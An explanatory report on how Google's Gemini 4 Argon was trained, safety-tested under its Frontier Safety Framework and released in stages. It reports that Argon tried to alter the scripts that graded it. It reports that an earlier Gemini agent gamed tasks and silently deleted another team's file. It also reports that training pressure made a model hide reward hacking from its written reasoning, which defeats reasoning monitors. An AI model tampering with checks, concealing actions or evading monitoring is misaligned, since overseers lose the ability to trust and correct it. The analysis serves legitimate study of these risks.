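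A reward model learns from comparisons because people are better at saying which of two answers they prefer than at marking either out of ten. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents the usual formula for predicting these preferences, which depends only on the gap between the scores the reward model gives the two answers. A one-point gap predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap predicts about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's actual choices.

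A model in training is rewarded for its score, which only approximates what its designers wanted. Researchers call earning the score without doing the task "reward hacking". If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to long, confident answers, the model being trained will soon give long, confident answers to everything. For this reason, DeepSeek used no learned reward model in its large-scale reasoning training. Automatic checks are harder to fool, though a program can still pass its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

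Rewards can also conflict. DeepSeek's model drifted between languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

### The objective

The standard objective balances the reward against how far the model has moved from where it started:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

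- x is a prompt and y is a response to it.
- R(x, y) is the reward for that response, a single number.
- E is the expected value, meaning the average over many prompts and over the responses the model itself produces.
- π is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities for every possible response. Researchers call it the policy.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that never changes. It is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
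- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. To estimate it, one samples responses from π and averages log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.
- β is a positive number that the engineers choose. It sets the price of moving away from the reference.

The last term is a penalty, included because the reward is imperfect. The reference model writes fairly normal text, and a strange response that happens to score well is usually one it would almost never produce. Such responses therefore receive a large penalty.

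The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e to the power R/β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Take a task that the reference model passes a quarter of the time, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If β is 1, the ideal model passes about 48% of the time. If β is 0.1, it passes more than 99.9% of the time, but it will also exploit any flaw in the reward just as strongly. Some developers drop the KL term that protects against this, as in DAPO, a 2025 method that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* covers.

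### Eight attempts at one task

No one can compute the ideal model directly because there are too many possible responses, so training approaches it in small steps. A popular method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO does without this second network by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts.

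Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

| Attempts | Reward | Calculation | Advantage |
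|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that pass | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 | about +1.73 |
| 6 that fail | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 | about −0.58 |

The update makes every token in the two passing attempts more likely and every token in the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits how much a single round can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% and a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 0.30, the objective gives no further benefit for raising it above 0.36. If the same token was in a failing attempt, there is no further benefit for lowering it below 0.24. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model. After one update the model will pass this task slightly more often, and training moves on to thousands of other tasks before returning to this one.

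Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is crude. If an attempt diagnoses the bug correctly but fails because of a typo, training penalizes the diagnosis along with the typo. Good diagnoses appear more often in attempts that pass, so these unfair penalties tend to average out, but only over many attempts.

Task difficulty also matters. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, however much computing power the attempts used. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model sometimes gets right, and they have to become harder as the model improves. This is one good reason to want the "much larger base models" Pichai spoke of in July. A stronger base model will occasionally solve problems that a weaker one never does, and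 reinforcement learning can then train it on those problems.

The example illustrates a public method. Google has not disclosed whether it trained Gemini 4 with GRPO, what value of β it used, if any, or how many attempts the model made per task.

### Coding, tools and long tasks

An attempt at a real software task is much longer than an answer to a question, and the model may receive a reward only after a few hundred steps. Shen and colleagues identify delayed feedback and assigning credit over time as the main difficulties this kind of training adds. A wrong decision at step 12 can ruin everything after it, but a single failing score at the end doesn't show that step 12 caused the failure.

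Reinforcement learning is also slow. DeepSeek listed its use for software engineering as an unsolved problem because checking the results took too long. In a hypothetical but realistic case, each update uses 500 tasks with eight attempts at each, and running a project's tests takes ten minutes per attempt, so one update requires about 667 hours of testing. A laboratory can spread that testing over many machines, but somebody still has to build the 500 tasks, with tests that a model can't pass by cheating.

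This helps explain Google's trouble with agentic coding. A company that is a year late in building such tasks can't make up the delay by training a bigger model, though it can use the bigger model once the tasks exist. This also partly supports Kavukcuoglu's argument for working on Flash, since most of what a team learns about its tasks and rewards on a small model will carry over to a large one.

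### Safety training

Developers use the same tools to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and not to refuse harmless ones. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the methods it uses to align models with its content policies. Google also adds filters outside the model, which catch some of what the training misses.

Research from inside the company suggests that most of this refinement comes from fine-tuning. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the versions Google sells. The team tested how often the models gave unsafe responses, how often they refused innocent requests that looked harmful, and how they handled ethical dilemmas. It also asked them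 to speed up code timed by a script they were not supposed to edit, and counted how often they cheated. The models given only fine-tuning were remarkably similar to the finished ones on all these tests, which the team had not expected.

One reply to *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. The experiment can't rule this out. If the later training changed little, either there was little left to fix or the training was too weak to fix it. Another reader asked what the team counted as supervised fine-tuning, which matters because a broad definition would make the result less surprising. The team warned against applying the finding to other companies' models and said it might not hold for later versions of Gemini.

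If the finding applies to Gemini 4, an early version would be about as safe as a late one from the same training, but both could still be unsafe.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, any of which could in principle become the product. They choose among these rather than automatically taking the last one, because later training can make some abilities worse. A week of training on code, for example, may improve a model's programming but worsen its ordinary conversation, so someone has to decide which loss is acceptable.

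Test scores are a limited guide to which checkpoint is best. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and each score has a random error of about one point, the highest score will on average be almost two points above the mean. If a laboratory picks the top scorer and advertises its score, that score partly reflects luck. The laboratory can correct for this by running new tests on the chosen checkpoint, but that takes time.

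Safety testers also sometimes evaluate a checkpoint that is not quite the released model. xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had run all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". The difference from the released model was presumably small, but the faster a laboratory trains, the more a model can change while testers are still evaluating an earlier version.

A checkpoint also has to be worth releasing alongside the company's other products. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If the report is right, Google had several versions of the unreleased model that presumably worked but did not justify its higher price.

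### Several releases from one base model

Pre-training is the expensive part, so developers reuse the resulting model. They can continue post-training from a released checkpoint, or go back to the base model and post-train it again with better tasks. They can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one, which is called distillation.

Google previously based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Each newer model has the same architecture as the older one. Neither card explains what "based on" involved, but the most likely meaning is more post-training, since the two Flash models came out nine weeks apart.

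Kavukcuoglu's promise of quick updates was therefore reasonable, because once Google had the base model, each new version needed only the later, cheaper part of the work. The four Gemini 4 models that appeared by 18 November also very probably did not come from four separate large pre-training runs.

### Why an early version can be good, and what can go wrong with it

The quality of an early checkpoint depends on how much of the model's ability is already in the base model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a central debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or only brings out those it acquired in pre-training.

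The most striking evidence for the second view, described in the survey, is a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues found that weak or even random rewards could considerably improve a model's performance in mathematics. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. They think the training made the model use good habits it already had, such as working through a problem in code. However, Zhao and colleagues found that models do discover strategies the base model lacked when training is long enough and the policy is periodically reset.

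Both can be true at different stages. Post-training seems to bring out existing abilities quickly and find new ones slowly. The exact solution given above supports this, because it only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and a response with almost no probability needs an enormous multiplier before it appears. A short period of post-training on a strong new base model could therefore produce a better product than a long period on an old, smaller one, which is the best technical argument for what Google did with Gemini 4.

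The early version is likely to perform unevenly, which is a risk for customers who get it. Training covers some kinds of task before others, so a model can be excellent at fixing Python programs but unreliable at a seemingly easier task that its developers have not yet trained it on. Benchmark averages hide these gaps, and a company that tries the model on ten typical jobs may not discover them until it tries another.

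Reward hacking is more complicated, because more training can make it worse. *Beyond the Black Box* covers work from 2023 that expressed the true quality of a model's responses as a function of the model's KL divergence from the reference. In such experiments, quality typically rises at first and then falls, while the measured reward keeps rising. This suggests that stopping early protects against reward hacking, but it also gives developers fewer rounds in which to watch models exploit loopholes in their rewards, close those loopholes, and train again. Google had reason to take the problem seriously with Gemini 4, since Argon tried to alter its own grading during training.

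A finished model may still behave badly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's last Flash model before Gemini 4, gamed the task in 62.8% of scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8%. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. The size of the gap between the two models suggests that what developers reward matters far more than a few extra weeks of training.

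### The pace of Gemini 4

Google made the main steps in Gemini 4's development public in under three months.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Google announces that pre-training has begun | 0 |
| 22 July | Pichai tells analysts "We are now training Gemini 4" | 1 |
| 23 September | Kavukcuoglu describes the model as in early post-training | 64 |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon | 71 |
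| 13 October | General availability | 84 |

Outsiders expected Gemini 4 to take longer. 9to5Google guessed November or December, based on Google's past releases. FutureSearch's *Gemini 4 general availability date* counted from a start on 21 July and allowed for normal testing. It gave a middle estimate of 15 June 2027 and only a 10% chance of release by 15 March 2027. Google released the model five months before that March date.

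A miss of that size suggests that one of the forecast's assumptions was wrong, and the start date is the most obvious candidate. Pichai said on 22 July that "We have started" the run, which would also have been true if it had started in May. On the same call he said he was very excited by the progress he was seeing on Gemini 4, but a huge training run has hardly any progress to show after one day. He may have meant the smaller trial models that laboratories train before a big run, but an earlier start seems at least as likely. The 64 days are best read as the minimum time between the start of pre-training and the interview.

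Google may still have done the whole run in about nine weeks. Training a model twice the size on the same amount of data takes roughly twice the calculation, but no more time if twice as many chips work equally efficiently. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* reports that Alphabet had just raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, which is consistent with using more chips. Pichai also mentioned a new network that can join a million AI chips at several sites into one supercomputer, but he described it as a product for customers and did not connect it with Gemini 4.

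The start date affects both the record for speed and the likely explanation for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. If pre-training began in the spring, Gemini 4 was already competing with Gemini 3.5 Pro for chips before the June deadline, which makes computing power a much better explanation for the delay than if pre-training began on 21 July.

If the base model was still in training on 21 July, as Google's wording implies, Argon had at most ten weeks of post-training before Google announced it. A few weeks is more likely, because Kavukcuoglu described the work as early. Some of the preparation could have happened sooner, since engineers can try out their methods on a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training and could reuse examples, coding tasks and tests from the Flash models. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu later partly credited the pace to AI systems that help build their successors.

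A few weeks is enough to bring out much of what a strong base model can do, but it leaves very little time to find flaws in the rewards, correct them and train again. Google's safety testers had to work during the same weeks, on a model that was probably still changing.

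## Safety testing and safeguards for Gemini 4

When Kavukcuoglu said on 23 September that an early version would come as soon as possible, Google was still testing Gemini 4 for safety and building its safeguards. Twenty days later, it put the model on general sale. Before then, Google had to decide whether Gemini 4 could help someone cause a catastrophe or could do serious damage on its own, and whether the safeguards reduced those risks enough. It had already committed to a procedure for deciding this, the Frontier Safety Framework.

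### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, becoming the third frontier AI company with such a framework, according to the Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only severe risks from the most powerful abilities of frontier models. The company's other policies cover offensive or inaccurate answers.

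Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defined the main levels roughly as follows.

| Risk domain | A model reaches the level if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
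| Cyberattacks | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation |
| AI research, acceleration | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| AI research, automation | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
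| Misalignment | understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control |

Version 3.1 merged AI research and misalignment into one domain, which Google's report on Argon calls loss of control. This makes sense because a model that does much of a laboratory's research has many more opportunities to interfere with it.

Google can't measure "additional expected harm" directly. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google drew up CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, then looked at how much harm the model might add to each. In simplified form, the calculation for one scenario is:

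additional expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

- N is the number of attempts people make.
- p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model.
- p₁ is the chance that it succeeds with the model's help.
- H is the harm that one success causes.

In an invented example, there are 20 attempts, the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and each success causes 10,000 deaths. The model then adds 2,000 expected deaths. Tests of the model can inform only the difference between p₁ and p₀. The other numbers are matters of judgement, so two careful laboratories could disagree about whether the same model had reached a critical level. Google called its estimates "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data and used them to decide which scenarios deserved most attention.

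Version 3.1 also introduced the tracked capability level, or TCL. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in a note added to an older post about version 3.0. In that post, Google had reserved critical levels for threats that need "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". A tracked level is presumably less severe, and Google monitors it without all the consequences of a critical level. Google added tracked levels only in certain domains, and it assessed Argon against those for CBRN and loss of control.

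An intermediate level is useful because without one, the only reported result is "not reached" until a model reaches the more serious level. The Substack analysis counts the tracked levels among the main improvements in version 3.1. It also describes a stricter security standard, called Security Level 2+, as a welcome change. Security matters because someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could run it without Google's safeguards.

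### What must happen when a model may have reached a level

Google runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed it too, but Google judged that the model still fell short of the critical level, according to the model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Google kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place anyway.

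Google DeepMind describes a more thorough assessment that goes beyond these tests. It includes a systematic search for risks, a broad analysis of the model's abilities, and an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model has reached a critical level, Google needs a safety case, which is a documented argument that its safeguards make release acceptable. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the rule, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google can deploy the model broadly.

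The word "broadly" leaves room for a limited release of Gemini 4 before that approval. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced AI research levels, because such models can do damage even if they are never sold. Google's engineers were using Gemini 4 in Antigravity by 23 September, so the loss-of-control assessment was relevant before any customer had access.

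Nobody outside the company has a veto at any of these steps. Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and Google decides when that is. The Substack analysis calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The objection is reasonable because the executives who want an early release and the body that approves it belong to the same company.

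### Biological and cyber risks

Google DeepMind applied the framework to Argon in its October safety and security report. For CBRN, it assessed both the critical and tracked levels, added static evaluations, and reported independent external testing. For cyberattacks, it assessed the critical level and again reported external testing.

Both assessments depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, testers who give it one attempt will usually see it fail, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A determined attacker can also try ten times, so a test with too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

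Press accounts said that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological and cyber critical levels. This means that the evidence no longer proved the model safe without added safeguards, which is a weaker claim than that Argon had reached those levels. The claim is plausible for cyberattacks, since the two previous Pro models had already passed the alert threshold. The report also covers tests of Google's misuse safeguards specifically for cybersecurity and CBRN. This fits the press accounts but only weakly supports them, because Google applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

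The press also reported that Argon solved 12 of 12 simulated attacks. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty, so Argon could still fail fairly often in longer use. A perfect score also doesn't show how much harder a task the model could have managed. How well success in a simulation carries over to a real network depends on details such as whether anyone is defending it.

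### Manipulation

Google DeepMind wrote about eleven pages on the critical level for harmful manipulation, more than it wrote on the corresponding level for either CBRN or cyberattacks. Manipulation is hard to test because whether a conversation changes someone's mind depends on the person, and a change of mind in a study may not last or affect what anyone does. Outside testers also examined this domain.

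The report's chapter on misuse safeguards has no separate tests for manipulation. One explanation is that Google saw no sign that Argon was near the critical level. Another is that safeguards against manipulation are harder to define, since the same skill can be used to persuade a person to stop smoking or to hand over their savings.

### Loss of control and AI research

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" with Argon, but also found that some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

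These findings are compatible because a large gain in one part of the work can produce only a modest gain overall. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 70% of the original time, so it runs about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

They are harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's later remark that AI systems helping to build their successors were partly responsible for Gemini 4's pace. He may have meant the automated components, or gains too small to count as significant in the report. A company also has an incentive to describe its AI as a powerful research tool in an interview and as a limited one in a risk assessment.

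The report also covers alignment, including cheating, specification gaming (closely related to reward hacking) and overreach (doing more than anyone authorised). These were practical concerns because Argon had tried during training to alter the scripts that graded it. This shows that the model would tamper with a check on its own work when training gave it an incentive to, but not that it had any long-term plan, since changing the grade is a very direct way to earn reward.

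Google's report also includes a short section on AI control, which covers monitoring a model and preventing harmful actions.

### Whether a model's reasoning can be trusted

Testers worry that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Either would make a dangerous model look safe. Google DeepMind examined both possibilities in its CBRN assessment, where a low score counts in favour of release. A common check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to see whether it mentions being tested.

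That check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and an experiment in Google's report gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written thoughts. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

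Together, these figures are more worrying than any one of them alone. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, 1,000 hacks would become 1,260.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 | −10% |
| Silent | 112 | about 459 | about four times as many |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining slightly, when it was actually rising by a quarter. In a comparable run, Google hid the thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the thoughts therefore probably caused the apparent decline, though two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a model like Argon.

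Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model available in October. Nobody knew this when Google released it in February, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. A longer wait before release would help with risks that testers already know how to measure, but it would help with unknown risks only if somebody invented the right test in the meantime.

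### Safeguards and staged access

Google DeepMind describes several layers of protection for Argon. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, other safeguards operate while it answers, and after launch Google monitors use and can act against accounts. Google tested the misuse safeguards for two qualities that don't always go together: coverage, meaning whether they apply to all the requests they should, and robustness, meaning whether they withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

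Limiting access is another safeguard. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that, in the limited release, Google gave vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program a version without guardrails. The first outside users therefore had the fewest restrictions. This is a reasonable way to handle the risk of misuse, because defenders need to do things that guardrails would block, and Google knew who they were. Vetting users does much less to prevent loss of control, since it doesn't change how the model behaves.

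Google promised wider access to Gemini 4 Carbon "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and improving the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Kavukcuoglu had used almost the same wording for Gemini 4 in September, but without the safety condition. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

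Each model went from limited release to general availability in 13 days. Staging therefore delayed general availability only briefly, and it gave Google a chance to fix problems before millions of people had access. The identical interval could be a coincidence, or it could mean that Google plans on about two weeks. If Google does plan on that, it matters whether a bad finding would make it wait longer, and neither release provides evidence on that.

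Carbon strained the arrangement more than Argon did, because Google announced Carbon only 15 days after Argon's general release. The two probably share a base model, so some of Argon's test results would also apply to Carbon. The cyber results would not, because Google presented Carbon as substantially better at cyber work.

### When Google publishes its safety documents

Google had already drawn criticism in spring 2025, when it released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's earlier promises, including a G7 code that commits companies to publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and similar pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release.

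Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google told them that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version of the model became fully available.

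Google did not treat a preview as a release, but its critics pointed out that the public could already use the model. The critics had the better argument, because a model's risks depend on who can use it, whatever the company calls it.

The timing of Google's model cards then improved. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash to the days the models launched.

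| Date (2026) | Event or document |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and begins the limited release |
| 13 October | General availability |
| 13 October | Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present Google's approach to safety |
| 13 October | Latest date on Argon's model card |
| October, no day given | Safety and security report |

The full report is dated October, so it was not public at the limited release. It most likely appeared on 13 October with the post. An earlier version of the model card may have existed on 30 September, but Google DeepMind's list gives only the date of the latest update.

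Google's position is much stronger here than it was in 2025, because it had a safety post and a model card ready on 13 October, the day Argon became available to the public. The remaining criticism is that outsiders learned the results only after Google had already decided to release the model. That is early enough to inform customers but too late to let independent experts object.

One complaint on the page of a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz about Gemini 3's safety documents was that Google had not named its outside testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm even the basic facts. The following month, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testing partners.

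Less documentation is available for the later Gemini 4 models. When the newest entry on Google DeepMind's list of model cards was dated 5 November, the list had no card for Carbon, which had entered limited release eight days earlier and became generally available on 10 November. If Google followed the same practice as with Argon, a card would have been due on the day of general release. The list also had no cards for Hydrogen or Neon, but Neon's absence means little because Google did not release it until 18 November.

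## The first release, Gemini 4 Argon

Google released the promised early version in two steps. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, seven days after Kavukcuoglu's interview, and gave a group of cybersecurity organisations access. On 13 October, 20 days after the interview, it opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers.

### The Fairwind Program

The first outside users came through the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber-defence tools. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) introduced the program on 2 September, four weeks before Argon. According to GadgetBond's *What is Google’s Fairwind Program?* (2026), the program's first tools were Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security version of Google's small model, and CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs vulnerable code. Fortune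 says the program is intended for governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that maintain widely used software.

Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that more than 650 organisations had joined by 30 September, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. That is an average of more than 20 a day, so Google either vetted them quickly or already knew most of them well. Mills describes the first users as a small group, which suggests Google may have started with only some of the members.

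Defenders got access first because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to the people trying to fix them. A head start offsets part of the advantage attackers would have if both groups got the model on the same day. An attacker needs only one flaw to break in, while a defender has to find the flaw, repair it and get the repair to everyone who uses the software.

Google said Argon could find critical vulnerabilities, confirm they were real and patch them without human help. Google's main example came from Wiz, its cloud-security company, which scans critical public infrastructure for free. Argon found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed it. Zorz (2026) notes in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google did not name the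 software or say whether anyone had patched it. That makes the claim impossible to check, although naming software that might still be vulnerable would have been reckless.

Defenders had a 13-day head start over the public. That was long enough for an organisation to scan a great deal of code, but not to get patches installed in every hospital.

Google also wanted to learn from these users. Kavukcuoglu wrote in the announcement that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach", and the company said it was still adjusting its guardrails with feedback from early testers. But Fairwind members received a version without the cyber guardrails. Google could learn from their experience what the model was capable of, and therefore what the guardrails needed to block, but much less about whether the guardrails also blocked ordinary programmers' harmless work. Google would have needed other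 testers for that, or the same testers using both versions.

The limited release also helped Google commercially, because it could announce its flagship in the same two weeks as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol without first finishing the safeguards for the public version.

### General availability

The announcement alone would have only weakly fulfilled the promise, since Google had given Gemini 3.5 Pro to selected partners in July and that model never reached the public. On 30 September, Google gave no date for Argon's general launch, as Kanchwala noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. It said only that paid API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, would get access next.

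The release on 13 October went further than that, giving Argon to subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan on the same day as Ultra subscribers, in both the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search, according to Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026). Businesses and developers got it through Google's enterprise products and the API, as ケータイ Watch's *Google「Gemini 4 Argon」の提供スタート、APIや企業向けに加えAI Ultra/Proユーザーも利用可能に* (2026) reported from Japan, where it was already 14 October.

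The title of Kavukcuoglu's post in search results described Argon as "now available for everyone", but among consumers it was available only to those who paid. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) mentions only Pro and Ultra subscribers, so most of the app's users presumably saw no change that day. Subscribers had Argon in the app for about five weeks before Neon replaced it.

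In September, Kavukcuoglu presented the model as one for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. In October, Google also promised consumers better writing, with fewer clichés, less repetition and more direct answers. Oberoi reports that, at the same time, the Gemini app gained connections to more than 40 other apps and new ways to manage tasks.

### What Argon can do

Argon accepts text, images, video and speech, and produces text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is a million tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, equates that to about 1,500 A4 pages on its page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Many models had a window that large by 2026.

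The output limit was the bigger change. Earlier Gemini models could write at most 64,000 tokens in one response, and Argon can write up to a million, including its reasoning. An agent working on a large program may need to reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens before it finishes, and under the old limit it had to stop and start again in a new response. The API's Long Decode Continuation feature pauses a long response and resumes it in a follow-up request so that the connection doesn't time out.

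Google tried out the model on its own software. Thousands of its employees were using Argon by the end of September, and Riley and Zorz describe several large projects:

- Argon agents looked through data on memory use across Google's data centres and made changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes.
- Agents rewrote 32,000 lines of the speed-critical code in libgav1, Google's open-source video decoder, in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.
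- Other agents are translating more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, into Rust.

The new decoder runs 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version and produces identical video. This is good evidence of useful work, because anyone can compare the videos and time both programs. But the earlier version was itself a translation into Rust and may have been slow, and the figure doesn't show how the new decoder compares with the original. The Zircon code was still in audits and testing on 30 September, so it showed that Argon could write a lot of code, but not yet that the code was good enough to use.

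Reports from inside Google conflicted. Tulsee Doshi, the head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios that many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. On the same day, according to Mills, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. Bloomberg's report is easy to believe but not very informative, because with thousands of people using the model, some were very likely disappointed.

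### The price

Google introduced Argon at half price. A million input tokens cost $2 and a million output tokens cost $10, compared with planned regular prices of $4 and $20. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when GPT-6 Astra came out that OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for it. Argon was therefore 80% cheaper per token than Astra at first and would still be 60% cheaper at the regular price.

Google also took 95% off the price of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed. This matters a lot for agents, which usually send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens 50 times. Without the discount, those 5 million input tokens would cost $10 at the introductory price. With it, all but the first 100,000 cost ten cents per million, and the total falls to about 70 cents.

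### Google's own benchmarks

Google published a large set of benchmark results with the announcement. VentureBeat counted 18 benchmarks, of which Argon led 12 outright, Riley reports. The results included these:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Argon | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 77.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, 74.2%; GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business tasks | 51.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% |
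| CWE-bench v1 | Fixing security flaws | 68% | Tied for first |

Argon did not take the lead from Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, or from Astra on FrontierSWE v2, another test of software engineering.

The count of 12 out of 18 is less precise than it sounds. Google chose the 18 benchmarks, and another equally reasonable selection would have produced a different count. The count also treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of nine points. Mills raises the familiar objection that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, so the scores overstate how good the models are at real work.

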